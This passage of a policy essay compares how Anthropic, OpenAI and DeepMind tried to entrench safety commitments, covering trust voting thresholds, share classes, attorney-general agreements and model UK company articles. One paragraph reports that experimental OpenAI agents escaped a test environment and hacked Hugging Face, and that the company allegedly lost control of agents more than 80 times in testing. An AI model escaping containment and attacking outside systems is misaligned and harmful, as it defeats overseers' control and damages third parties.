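| Separate votes, all of them required | More than half of the founders' voting common stock, of the Series A preferred stock, and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A, and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One combined vote | 75% of all voting power, leaving out Class T | 85% of all voting power, leaving out Class T |
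| Directors' approval, needed with either route | 75% of the board | 75% of the board |

Under the later rules, anyone with more than 15% of the voting power could defeat the combined vote. The separate votes depended heavily on the founders. If seven founders held equal amounts of stock, five would have had only 71% of the founders' stock, so any two could block the separate votes.

The board's approval mattered at least as much. On a board of five, 75% means four votes. While the trust elected one director, the other four could have approved a change without that director. Once it elected three, the other two needed votes from two of those three.

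Stein-Perlman concluded that this would protect the trust well against changes to the charter. He was more worried about the trust agreement, the document that governs the trustees, which Anthropic had not published and Morley and colleagues had only outlined. It could contain easier ways to replace the trustees or direct their votes. He singled out the stockholders' right to "enforce" the trust, which sounded to him like a simple way to subvert it.

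He later softened this view in a comment under a copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* posted on another forum. An independent person had told him that such enforcement rights were normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trust broke its own rules, though he had not verified this. After trying to work out who held which shares, he also tentatively called the charter's threshold "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, or at least let an outsider he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns.

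It is also unclear how an override would work legally. The trustees are the only holders of Class T stock, so they should be able to use Delaware's class vote to block an amendment that reduced their powers. Stein-Perlman found a clause that seemed to bar Anthropic from disempowering the holder of the Class T stock at all while that stock existed. He thought this reading looked "crazy" given the rules for changing the same rights, and suspected he had misunderstood the clause.

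The class vote can be avoided without amending the charter. A charter can provide from the start that a class loses its rights when a specified vote takes place. The name "Transfer Approval Threshold" suggests another method, in which the stockholders approve a transfer of the Class T stock to a new holder. The Class T rights would stay the same, but the new holder would exercise them.

The charter also gave the trust some protection against a change of control. From July 2024, Anthropic had to give the trust five days' notice before selling or transferring stock that carried half or more of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2%, though he did not know what drawbacks that would have for the company.

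### The share classes of 2026

Anthropic rewrote the structure before it went public. In September 2026 it asked its stockholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks Palantir-style voting control for seven co-founders ahead of IPO*, citing The Information. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, sets out five classes of common stock. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, describes them in almost the same words.

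| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of votes on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

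The Class F share lets the founders decide most questions that go to a vote of all stockholders, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Its number of votes rises as the company issues voting stock, much as that of the Reuters Founders Share did. If other stockholders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issues another 5 billion voting shares, the Class F share has about 15.06 billion.

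Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share. A majority normally decides, so four votes are enough, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, though some decisions need a larger majority. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which summarises the final prospectus. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore cannot direct the share alone.

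The Class T share elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The share has no vote on general matters. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, because it acts only through the directors it elects.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-seat board is "trickier" than the others. If the trust could not fill that seat freely, it would have only three dependable directors, and the choice of the fourth could decide who controlled the board. An empty seat would cause a similar problem, because the filing promises the trust a majority of the board's "authorized members", which means all seats, including vacant ones.

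Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some of the usual requirements for independent directors. It has used that exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominating and governance committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*

### What became of the older thresholds

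The 85% vote of 2024 dates from before the company listed and shouldn't be taken as the present rule. The alternative route counted the votes of Series A and other preferred stock. Companies normally convert such stock into common stock when they go public, and the voting structure in the 2026 filing uses only common stock, so that formula could not have continued as written.

The Class T share still has its own amendment conditions, separate from the rules for general votes. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they act with the employees. This suggests that the founders' 50.1% of general votes is not enough to remove the trust's powers. Employees vote through Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the Anthropic shares they have pledged to charity.

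There has been an important change in who can override the trust. Morley and colleagues write that the 2023 design protected "the interests of stockholders", who then included large outside investors. Under the 2026 structure, any majority that counts the Class F votes must include the founders, so outside investors cannot form one alone. According to Mowshowitz, the power to override the trust now lies mainly with people who work at Anthropic.

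### When the founders leave

The founders can lose their extra votes. Libnanews reports that if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. The process would take almost 18 months. According to CNA, founders stay eligible by keeping a minimum number of shares. Dissolving the founders' company can also end the arrangement.

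The Class E shares expire at the same time, which ends the employees' part in overruling the trust. The trust would keep its right to elect most of the board, and holders of Class A stock would decide the other seats and general questions. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on but doubts it is suited to the job, because he considers it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

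The Standard reports that once the Class F share has gone, the directors will also divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms and elections in different years. A seven-member board would have groups of two or three, so nobody could replace more than three directors at one annual meeting. While the trust elects four directors, this does little more than slow changes to the other three seats. It would matter much more if the Class T stock had also disappeared, because an investor who had bought most of the votes would then need at least two annual elections to take over the board.

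### The public benefit clause

The trust and the public benefit are separate parts of the charter, with different protection. According to Stein-Perlman, the special thresholds of 2024 applied to the Class T provisions and the rules on amendment. He did not list the clause stating the public benefit, which would then have followed Delaware's ordinary rule for charter amendments.

If that is still so, the Class F share can provide the stockholder majority on its own, and four founders can direct its vote. The only obstacle would be the board, where four of the seven directors would have to agree. The three directors whom the trust does not elect would therefore need to persuade one of the trust's four. A charter that required a larger vote, or the trust's consent, would close this gap.

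The trust can respond by removing a Class T director who means to vote for the change. It must hear about the plan in time, so its right to advance notice of certain board actions is more important than it looks. That right dates from the original charter.

According to The Standard, the filing also says that if the Class T stock passed to somebody with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". The directors would therefore keep their duty to balance interests, and now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders with about 24,000 shares at the offer price can sue over it. But the new holder of the Class T stock would have chosen most of the directors.

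### Is the override a safeguard or a weakness?

Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's override a "kill switch" and see it as a useful limit on the trustees. Trustees who know that others can dismiss them have a reason to avoid reckless decisions. But they may also avoid necessary ones, and Fried and Reiter accept that the override makes the trustees more likely to do too little.

Fried and Reiter suggest that the override may be why Anthropic has escaped a crisis like the one at Ben & Jerry's. The record is too short to show that. The trust's appointees first formed a board majority in April 2026 and the paper came out in May, so these guardians had hardly begun to use the power that the override restrains. Fried and Reiter also say investors can use the override to fire the trustees. Under the 2024 charter, 75% of the directors had to agree too, so investors would have needed support from directors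 whom the trustees had chosen, unless the trust agreement offered an easier way.

The case against an override is that an investor could buy enough stock to remove the trust's powers, replace cautious managers with ones who release products faster, and sell after the share price rises. The investor gains more from this when the safety policy costs more, so the trust would be weakest when its decisions were expensive.

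A company could make this harder by giving large holders fewer votes per share. If votes rose with the square root of a holding, an investor with a million shares would have 1,000 votes, only ten times as many as an employee with 10,000 shares. But the investor could get round the rule by spreading its shares among many accounts.

Anthropic has dealt with hostile investors more bluntly, by giving the founders a voting majority. Its large technology backers also have little voting power. Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, and Mowshowitz notes that both receive non-voting Class N shares. But share classes don't limit their influence as suppliers. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and a company that depends on a few suppliers has to consider their wishes whatever their voting power.

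The founders and employees pose a different problem because they own much of the company and work on the products that the trust is meant to restrain. The amended prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, lists founders' holdings that total about 1.7 billion shares, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warned that staff paid in equity would push an AI developer towards profit.

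Anthropic has partly answered that objection. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, and employees who have pledged more shares get more Class E votes. People who plan to give their shares away have less to gain personally from a higher share price, though they may still want one because their charities would receive more.

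Anthropic argues for allowing changes to the trust because nobody has tried such an arrangement before. Morley and colleagues call it "a kind of modest experiment", and the 2026 filing cites the need to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This is a fair point, since a badly designed trust with a permanent majority on the board could do lasting damage, and Delaware law has few precedents that would help repair it. If only the trustees could change the arrangement, there would also be nobody to correct them.

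But the original plan was for that flexibility to shrink, with the required majority growing as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. The last increase took effect in November 2025. Less than a year later, just before a public offering that raised more money than any before it, Anthropic asked its stockholders to approve a different structure. The schedule of rising majorities therefore did not make the terms permanent, though the trust did not necessarily become weaker, because the new rules stop outside investors from overruling it on their own.

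### Which parts are entrenched, and against whom

| Provision | Whom it holds against | Who could still change it or get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The trust's right to elect most of the board | Public investors, and apparently the founders acting alone | The founders together with the employees; the trustees, if they consent to a change |
| The founders' 50.1% of general votes | Public investors, and any dilution by new shares | The founders, by agreeing to give it up or by leaving |
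| The public benefit clause | Investors who lack the board's support | The founders and a majority of the directors, unless the charter requires more |

All three provisions protect most strongly against public investors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic warned buyers that the structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors. An investor who buys Class A stock to force a change of mission would need the founders, the directors or both to cooperate.

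The charter gives much less protection to particular safety commitments. Stein-Perlman reviewed the 2024 certificate and considered everything in it standard except the public benefit, the Class T stock, the board's composition and the amendment rules. His list did not include a safety framework, the published policy that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. If the charter does not mention that policy, the directors can rewrite the policy without stockholder approval or a special majority. Its protection comes from the directors the trust chooses and from the trust's willingness to replace them.

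## OpenAI and the consent of state attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, and state attorneys general supervise charities. It therefore has outside supervisors it did not choose, whereas Anthropic designed its own guardian and wrote the rules for overriding it. When OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company, two attorneys general could have gone to court to stop it, and they used that power to bargain with it.

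### The protections before 2025

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners who opposed the restructuring, describes how the nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary. The nonprofit's board managed it. Investors' returns were capped, and any profit above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft could use OpenAI's technology but not AGI, which the nonprofit had reserved the right to govern.

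Under a cap of 20 times the investment, for example, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $200 million, however valuable OpenAI became. OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its caps when it abolished them.

Charity law reinforced these rules. The nonprofit has no shareholders, so no group of owners can agree to drop its purpose. Its directors choose their own successors and must use its assets for the mission. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets there.

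### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino, and within days the board reinstated Altman. All but one of the original directors then left. Fried and Reiter write that the researchers who seemed most concerned about safety eventually left too, to start ventures that could compete with OpenAI.

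The rules had not changed, and the directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not stop the staff from resigning. If 700 people had moved to Microsoft, the board would have kept its mission and its caps, but the company would have had almost no employees. Owners can escape an entrenched article by moving the business elsewhere, and here the staff could have done the same without a vote.

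Fried and Reiter treat the episode as a case of guardians doing too much. But the directors gave way within days, which also supports the opposite complaint, that guardians do too little.

### The bargain of October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan under which the nonprofit would lose control of the business to a public benefit corporation and work separately on health care, education and science. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October, and she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for a different plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would stay in charge. Bonta and OpenAI signed the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) on 27 October. Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, after securing similar commitments.

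The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, at the closing the Foundation held 26% of the Group's stock, worth about $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The profit caps are gone, so all the stock shares in profits in the same way. The Foundation will receive more stock if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

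The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint directors and lets it remove them. Not For Private Gain found a clause in the Group's charter that also lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% cannot block such a vote alone, but removing a director against its wishes would take about nine-tenths of the other votes. The Foundation would choose the replacements in any case.

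While the Foundation holds Class N stock, the Group needs its written approval to change the mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other stock that can vote on directors. It also needs approval for charter changes that single out the Class N holder for harm, "including by way of merger or otherwise". That wording matters because, in *Warner*, a Delaware court allowed a merger to remove rights that a charter protected only against amendment. The clause on changing the mission, as the memorandum quotes it, doesn't include that wording, but this makes little difference while the Foundation appoints the directors who would have to propose a merger.

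Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance its purpose against stockholders' returns. On safety and security issues, the Group's charter lets them consider only the mission. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can make the Group reduce a risk or halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, is not a director of the Group but can attend its board meetings.

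### Where each commitment is written

| Commitment | Where it is written | Who can enforce it | When it ends | How it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the Group's directors | The Group's charter and the agreements with both states | The Foundation, and the attorneys general if it neglects its duties | When the Foundation gives up its Class N stock | With the Foundation's approval, after 21 days' notice to the attorneys general |
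| The Group's mission, and the mission-only rule on safety | The Group's charter and both states' agreements | The Foundation and the attorneys general | No end date | By charter amendment with the Foundation's written approval; a change of mission also needs 21 days' notice |
| The committee's power over safety decisions | A contract between the Foundation and the Group, and a 2024 board resolution, neither of them public | The Foundation and the attorneys general | No published end date | By agreement between the Foundation and the Group; California must receive any material amendment |
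| Free staff, research and technology for the Foundation | An unpublished services contract | The Foundation and the attorneys general | Only if the Foundation consents in writing | By agreement between the Foundation and the Group |
| A second director who serves only the Foundation, a mostly independent Group board, and a yearly public report | The agreements with both states | The attorneys general | No end date | In California, by agreement with the attorney general |

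The only parties to the California memorandum are the attorney general and the Foundation, and the San Francisco Superior Court hears their disputes. Employees, customers and safety campaigners have no right to sue under the memorandum. Neither party can end it without the other's written consent.

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the corporate charter, commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does, and to help that project instead. This promise has a weaker basis than those in the table. The Group must publish the OpenAI Charter, but Not For Private Gain argues that the promise would bind the Group legally only if the Group's corporate charter included it.

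### Notice without a veto

OpenAI needs the California attorney general's consent to end the memorandum, but not to change the Group's mission. The Foundation only has to give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a new mission, a change of control or a material cut in its Class N rights.

Shareholders of a British company could delete its mission by unanimous agreement. If all of OpenAI's stockholders, including the Foundation, agreed to delete its mission, an attorney general could still ask a court to find that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the charity. No private guardian in the earlier cases could challenge unanimous owners in this way, but the state would have to act quickly and win in court.

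Three weeks is a short time for that. Jennings's review of the original restructuring took more than a year, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. The memorandum helps a little, because the notice period starts only once the Foundation has supplied all the material facts, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable costs of experts California hires.

A bigger gap is that the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up the Class N stock. If the board gave it up, California would still have an enforceable agreement, but with a charity that no longer controlled the business. The Foundation might first have to give notice of a change of control.

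The committee's contract has a different weakness. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the Group's board, so almost the same people could agree, on behalf of both parties, to narrow the committee's rights. They would have to tell California's attorney general, who could then object in court.

Altman is harder to dismiss than he was in 2023. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports that dismissing him now requires the votes of two-thirds of the Group's non-employee directors, where a simple majority of the nonprofit's board used to be enough. With eight such directors, six would have to agree, so any three could block it. The Foundation could get around this by replacing directors first, but most of its own board would have to support that.

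### What has happened since

On 18 May 2026, a federal jury ruled against Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, in his lawsuit against the company, so the new structure survived. The trial also produced evidence about how that structure works. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts Kolter's testimony that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be held back, and that nobody had resisted. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the Group as the part that "ensures safety".

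In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The mission-only rule appears to cover this kind of decision. It is not publicly known whether the committee had heard about earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help its part-time directors oversee the Group.

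On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as its second director who does not also sit on the Group's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the deal's first year, calls this the "bare minimum", though the appointment came seven weeks before the deadline.

The attorneys general have since become more aggressive. Delaware issued an investigative subpoena in November, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Two weeks later, California sued the Foundation and the Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas with little beyond public material. The state wants a court to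 order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that every major AI developer has identified the same problem, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

California brought this case under unfair-competition and nuisance law, which would also apply to a company with no charitable parent. The case is good evidence that Bonta is willing to confront OpenAI, but it does not test the 2025 commitments. A claim under the mission-only rule would probably be harder to prove, since the state would need to show what the directors had considered.

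#### The missing word

Critics also noticed that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. Fried told Gioino that this was "not that consequential", because the Foundation keeps its mandate and its veto on safety. The legal text supports him. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written before the restructuring, quotes the nonprofit's articles as aiming "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", without "safely". The October agreements kept the mission in the articles. The deletion may still reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it did not remove a legal duty.

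#### The postponed share offering

By mid-June 2026, OpenAI had filed confidentially for an initial public offering (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). On 1 December, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the offering was expected in the first half of 2027. OpenAI had also cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investor interest had fallen short.

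Fried predicted in June that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreements if the structure prevented it from getting a good price. No such request had become public by early December. Not For Private Gain reported in September that the Group had not amended its charter since the restructuring. A share offering could require new classes of stock, so the Foundation may soon make its first real use of its approval rights.

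### The case for the change and the case against it

OpenAI argues that it needed ordinary stock to raise capital and attract and keep staff. Under the new terms, the Foundation also benefits directly from the Group's growth. OpenAI defends the overlapping boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". That concern is reasonable after November 2023, because a nonprofit board that understood the business poorly could do a lot of damage.

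The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026. Before the change, it reportedly held only about 2%, but it also had the right to all profits above the caps. The Foundation gained from the exchange if OpenAI's profits would never have reached the caps, but it may have given up far more than it gained if AGI makes OpenAI enormously valuable, which is the possibility the caps were designed for.

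Critics say the Foundation will not use the control it kept. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. His claim overlooks the attempt to dismiss Altman, and Kolter later testified to two formal requests for delay. The complaint about conflicts of interest is stronger, because two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain also warns that the promise of extra stock after a tenfold price rise gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed.

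### An official as guardian

An attorney general's power comes from state law, so OpenAI's stockholders cannot vote it away, buy it out or dilute it. The members of a British community interest company likewise cannot remove its regulator's powers. Jennings and Bonta used their power to preserve the nonprofit's control, which OpenAI had planned to end, and to obtain the rule that only the mission may be considered in decisions about safety.

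The same officials also let OpenAI abolish the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Charity law gave them grounds to resist, but it did not stop them from accepting a compromise. Voters in both states elect their attorney general, and a successor could accept another compromise. California's attorney general and the OpenAI Foundation can also end the California memorandum by signing an agreement to do so.

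California also has a great deal of money at stake. Its AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The memorandum mentions jobs and tax revenue, and its first commitment keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state. Bonta sued anyway, but a future attorney general might weigh the state's financial interest differently.

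A stronger agreement would require written consent from the attorney general or a court before the Foundation could give up its Class N stock or approve a new mission. OpenAI would then have to persuade one of them before making the change, and the state would no longer have to find grounds for a lawsuit within three weeks.

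## DeepMind and what a UK AI developer could entrench

DeepMind began as a British company, so unlike OpenAI and Anthropic it could have used section 22. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, the year after the section came into force. They tried to protect its safety aims first through the terms of its sale to Google, then by negotiating for independence. Google accepted the terms but ended the negotiations in 2021.

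### DeepMind's bid for independence

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $650 million. In *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Suleyman set conditions that barred Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes and required a board, including the founders and prominent outsiders, to review ethics and safety. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. His account may therefore lean towards Hassabis's view, though it also draws on Google's side of the deal.

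Don Harrison, who handled acquisitions for Google, disliked the conditions because they would weaken Google's control over an expensive asset. As a lawyer, he also doubted that a company could sign a contract that kept it from pursuing its shareholders' best interests, and he feared that shareholders would sue. Google agreed anyway because its founders wanted Hassabis to lead their AI strategy.

The founders never again had as much bargaining power as when they sold DeepMind to Google. Hassabis received about $136 million, Suleyman $34 million and Legg $29 million, but they gave up their votes along with their shares. Google became the only owner, and a sole member can delete any article.

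Hassabis kept trying through Project Mario, a secret campaign between 2016 and 2019 to press Google's leaders for an independent safety board, according to *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*, an interview published by Executive Functions. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* reproduces the start of a 2021 *Wall Street Journal* report, which said DeepMind's senior managers had spent years seeking "an independent legal structure" for their sensitive research.

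DeepMind's proposals included a partial spin-out and a legal form that non-profit groups use, as Singh (2021) notes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* In Britain that form is usually the company limited by guarantee. It has no shares, so Google could not have owned shares in DeepMind or sold control of it to somebody else. The members could still have rewritten the articles, so DeepMind would also have needed an entrenched purpose and an independent member.

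A non-profit DeepMind would also have needed money, and would probably have relied on Google for it. Google could have set conditions or stopped paying. Soon after the sale, DeepMind's staff cost $260 million a year, about six times what the company had spent in its first three years combined.

Google ended the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, whereas the 2014 conditions had called for outside reviewers. Google had no legal reason to give more. It owned the shares and paid for the research, and the managers were asking it to give up control of a company it had already bought.

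Google's control has since become more direct. It merged its research unit, Google Brain, with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Observer's *Google DeepMind's 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026) reports that Google abolished the separate post of chief executive, and that the new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

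The ban on military use may not have lasted either. According to the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* (2026), Google has agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons, although Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that nothing like this would happen. The sale contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ban was still in force or covered models that Google developed later. If Google made the promise only to the sellers, nobody else could enforce it.

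The founders could have asked for a stronger protection in 2014 by having a special share in DeepMind issued to an independent charity, with a veto over changes to the articles. The charity would then have been a member of the company alongside Google. Google might have refused or paid less, since Harrison already considered the conditions it did accept unprecedented. The veto would also have covered only the British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, and not the Google companies that employed Google Brain's researchers.

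### Whether any AI developer uses section 22

There is no well-known example of an AI developer using section 22 to protect a safety commitment. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware companies, and DeepMind has a single owner. A smaller British developer may have done it without attracting attention, because the notice on the public register does not identify the protected article.

### Model articles for a developer with outside investors

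The seven articles below are illustrative and do not come from any existing company or published template. A developer would need a lawyer to adapt them.

Suppose a British developer has 1,000 ordinary shares with one vote each. Its founders, who are also its directors, hold 400, its staff hold 100 and outside investors hold 500. A charity called the Guardian holds one special share, which carries one vote and no right to profits. A special resolution therefore needs 751 of the 1,001 votes if everyone votes.

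#### Article 1: the company's objects

> These articles restrict the company's objects to developing and supplying artificial intelligence that benefits the public. The company may make and distribute profits, but public safety comes first where the two conflict.

Under section 31, a company's objects are unlimited unless its articles "specifically restrict" them, so a general statement of good intentions would not restrict them. A restriction also affects the directors' duty. Directors must normally promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, but if the company has another purpose, they must act in the way they honestly think most likely to achieve it. The *Companies Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* confirm that any company, not only a charity, can have "unselfish" objectives that prevail over its members' interests.

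This removes much of Harrison's worry for the directors of a British developer, because they would not be failing their shareholders by putting safety first. The worry would remain for a buyer such as Google, whose directors answer to its shareholders under Delaware law.

The weak point is that the directors decide, in good faith, what the purpose requires. Ranking safety above profit narrows their discretion, but they can still conclude that a model is safe.

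If the members change the objects, section 31 also means that the change takes effect only when the registrar of companies has recorded it. This gives the Guardian a little time to object, though the registrar does not consider whether the change is a good idea.

#### Article 2: the safety framework

> The company must maintain and publish a safety framework. The framework must set out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for, what result triggers each safeguard, and who decides whether a model has reached that result. The company must not train or release a frontier model except in accordance with the framework. A frontier model is one that is more capable, in any respect the framework covers, than every model the company has released.

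AI developers normally publish these frameworks as company policy, which the board can change at any meeting. Article 2 obliges the company to have a framework and follow it, and this obligation would still apply when new directors took over.

The definition of a frontier model changes as the company's own models improve, so it does not need a numerical threshold that somebody must keep updating. But it depends on an honest comparison, because a company could pick a test on which its new model scores no better than the old one.

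Article 2 does not require a good framework, so a document with a single test and a threshold that no model could reach would satisfy it. Article 3 protects whatever text is in force, so the founders should write a serious framework before the first investors arrive.

#### Article 3: consent before the framework is weakened

> The company must not weaken the framework without the Guardian's prior written consent. A change weakens the framework if it removes a test or safeguard, raises a threshold, or makes a requirement optional. If the company and the Guardian disagree about whether a change weakens the framework, an independent expert decides, and the old text applies until then.

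The directors can tighten the framework on their own but need the Guardian's consent to loosen it. Section 22 protects only the articles, and the framework is a separate document, so Article 3 restricts what the company may do to the framework. Article 6 uses section 22 to protect Article 3.

Some changes are neither clearly tighter nor clearly looser. If every new model gets full marks on a test, the company will want to replace the test with a harder one, which may measure something different. The Guardian needs its own technical staff to judge such changes, and whoever pays them must not gain influence over them.

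The drafter must also decide what happens if the Guardian doesn't reply. If silence counted as consent, the company could send 50 changes at once and wait. As Article 3 stands, silence counts as refusal, so the framework could not be changed if the Guardian stopped functioning. A reasonable compromise would be to let the company take the question to the expert after 30 days without a reply, provided the article names an outside body to choose the expert.

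Commercial pressure is harder to guard against in the drafting. If a rival releases a more capable model and the board says the company will fail unless it follows, the Guardian will face the choice that the Reuters trustees faced in 2007, and it may give way as they did.

#### Article 4: notice and reasons

> The company must publish every proposed change to the framework, with its reasons, at least 30 days before the change takes effect, and must give the Guardian the evidence on which it relied. The company may tighten the framework immediately if it publishes the change and its reasons within seven days.

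A member of a British company has a statutory right to a copy of its articles and of certain resolutions and court orders, but not to its test results. Article 4 gives the Guardian the evidence it needs to use its veto. It also informs employees, journalists and regulators, who have no vote. If the company changes the framework without giving the notice, the change does not take effect.

The published reasons may be worthless, because "to reflect the latest science" would fit almost any change and a judge would be reluctant to assess the quality of an explanation. The company will also have good reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model fails a weapons test could help someone misuse it. The Guardian should see the unredacted version under a duty of confidence, so that at least one outsider can check whether the company made the redactions in good faith.

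#### Article 5: keeping frontier work inside the company

> Without the Guardian's prior written consent, the company must not transfer a frontier model, or everything needed to reproduce one, to anyone else, and must not let another company use its staff, code or computing resources to train a frontier model. The Guardian must consent if the other company has adopted articles 1 to 7 and issued the Guardian an equivalent share.

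This blocks the easiest ways of avoiding an entrenched article, selling the business or doing the work in another company. The second sentence lets the developer reorganise its group as long as the same rules apply wherever the work goes.

Read literally, Article 5 would stop the developer from storing a model on rented servers, as most developers do. The drafter should make an exception for suppliers that only host the model and may not use or copy it for themselves.

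The article also cannot stop staff from leaving. If the research team resigned and started again elsewhere without taking any code, the company would not have transferred anything, and an investor could fund the team.

#### Article 6: changes to these articles

> The company may amend or repeal articles 1 to 7 only by special resolution and with the Guardian's prior written consent. The same conditions apply to amending or repealing this article. The Guardian's share is a separate class, carries a vote on every resolution, and is exempt from any compulsory transfer. Any change to articles 1 to 7 varies the rights of that class.

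Together, the founders and investors would have 900 of the 1,001 votes and would still need the Guardian's consent. Because the Guardian has a vote, the others also cannot agree unanimously without it, and its separate class helps protect it from buyouts and schemes of arrangement.

The Guardian can agree to a change, and a court can order one. The company should adopt Article 6 when it is formed, in case ministers bring section 22(2) into force.

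#### Article 7: the Guardian's right to sue

> The company owes its duties under articles 2 to 6 to the Guardian as a member, and the Guardian may enforce them in its own name. No resolution may authorise or ratify a breach of those articles without the Guardian's consent.

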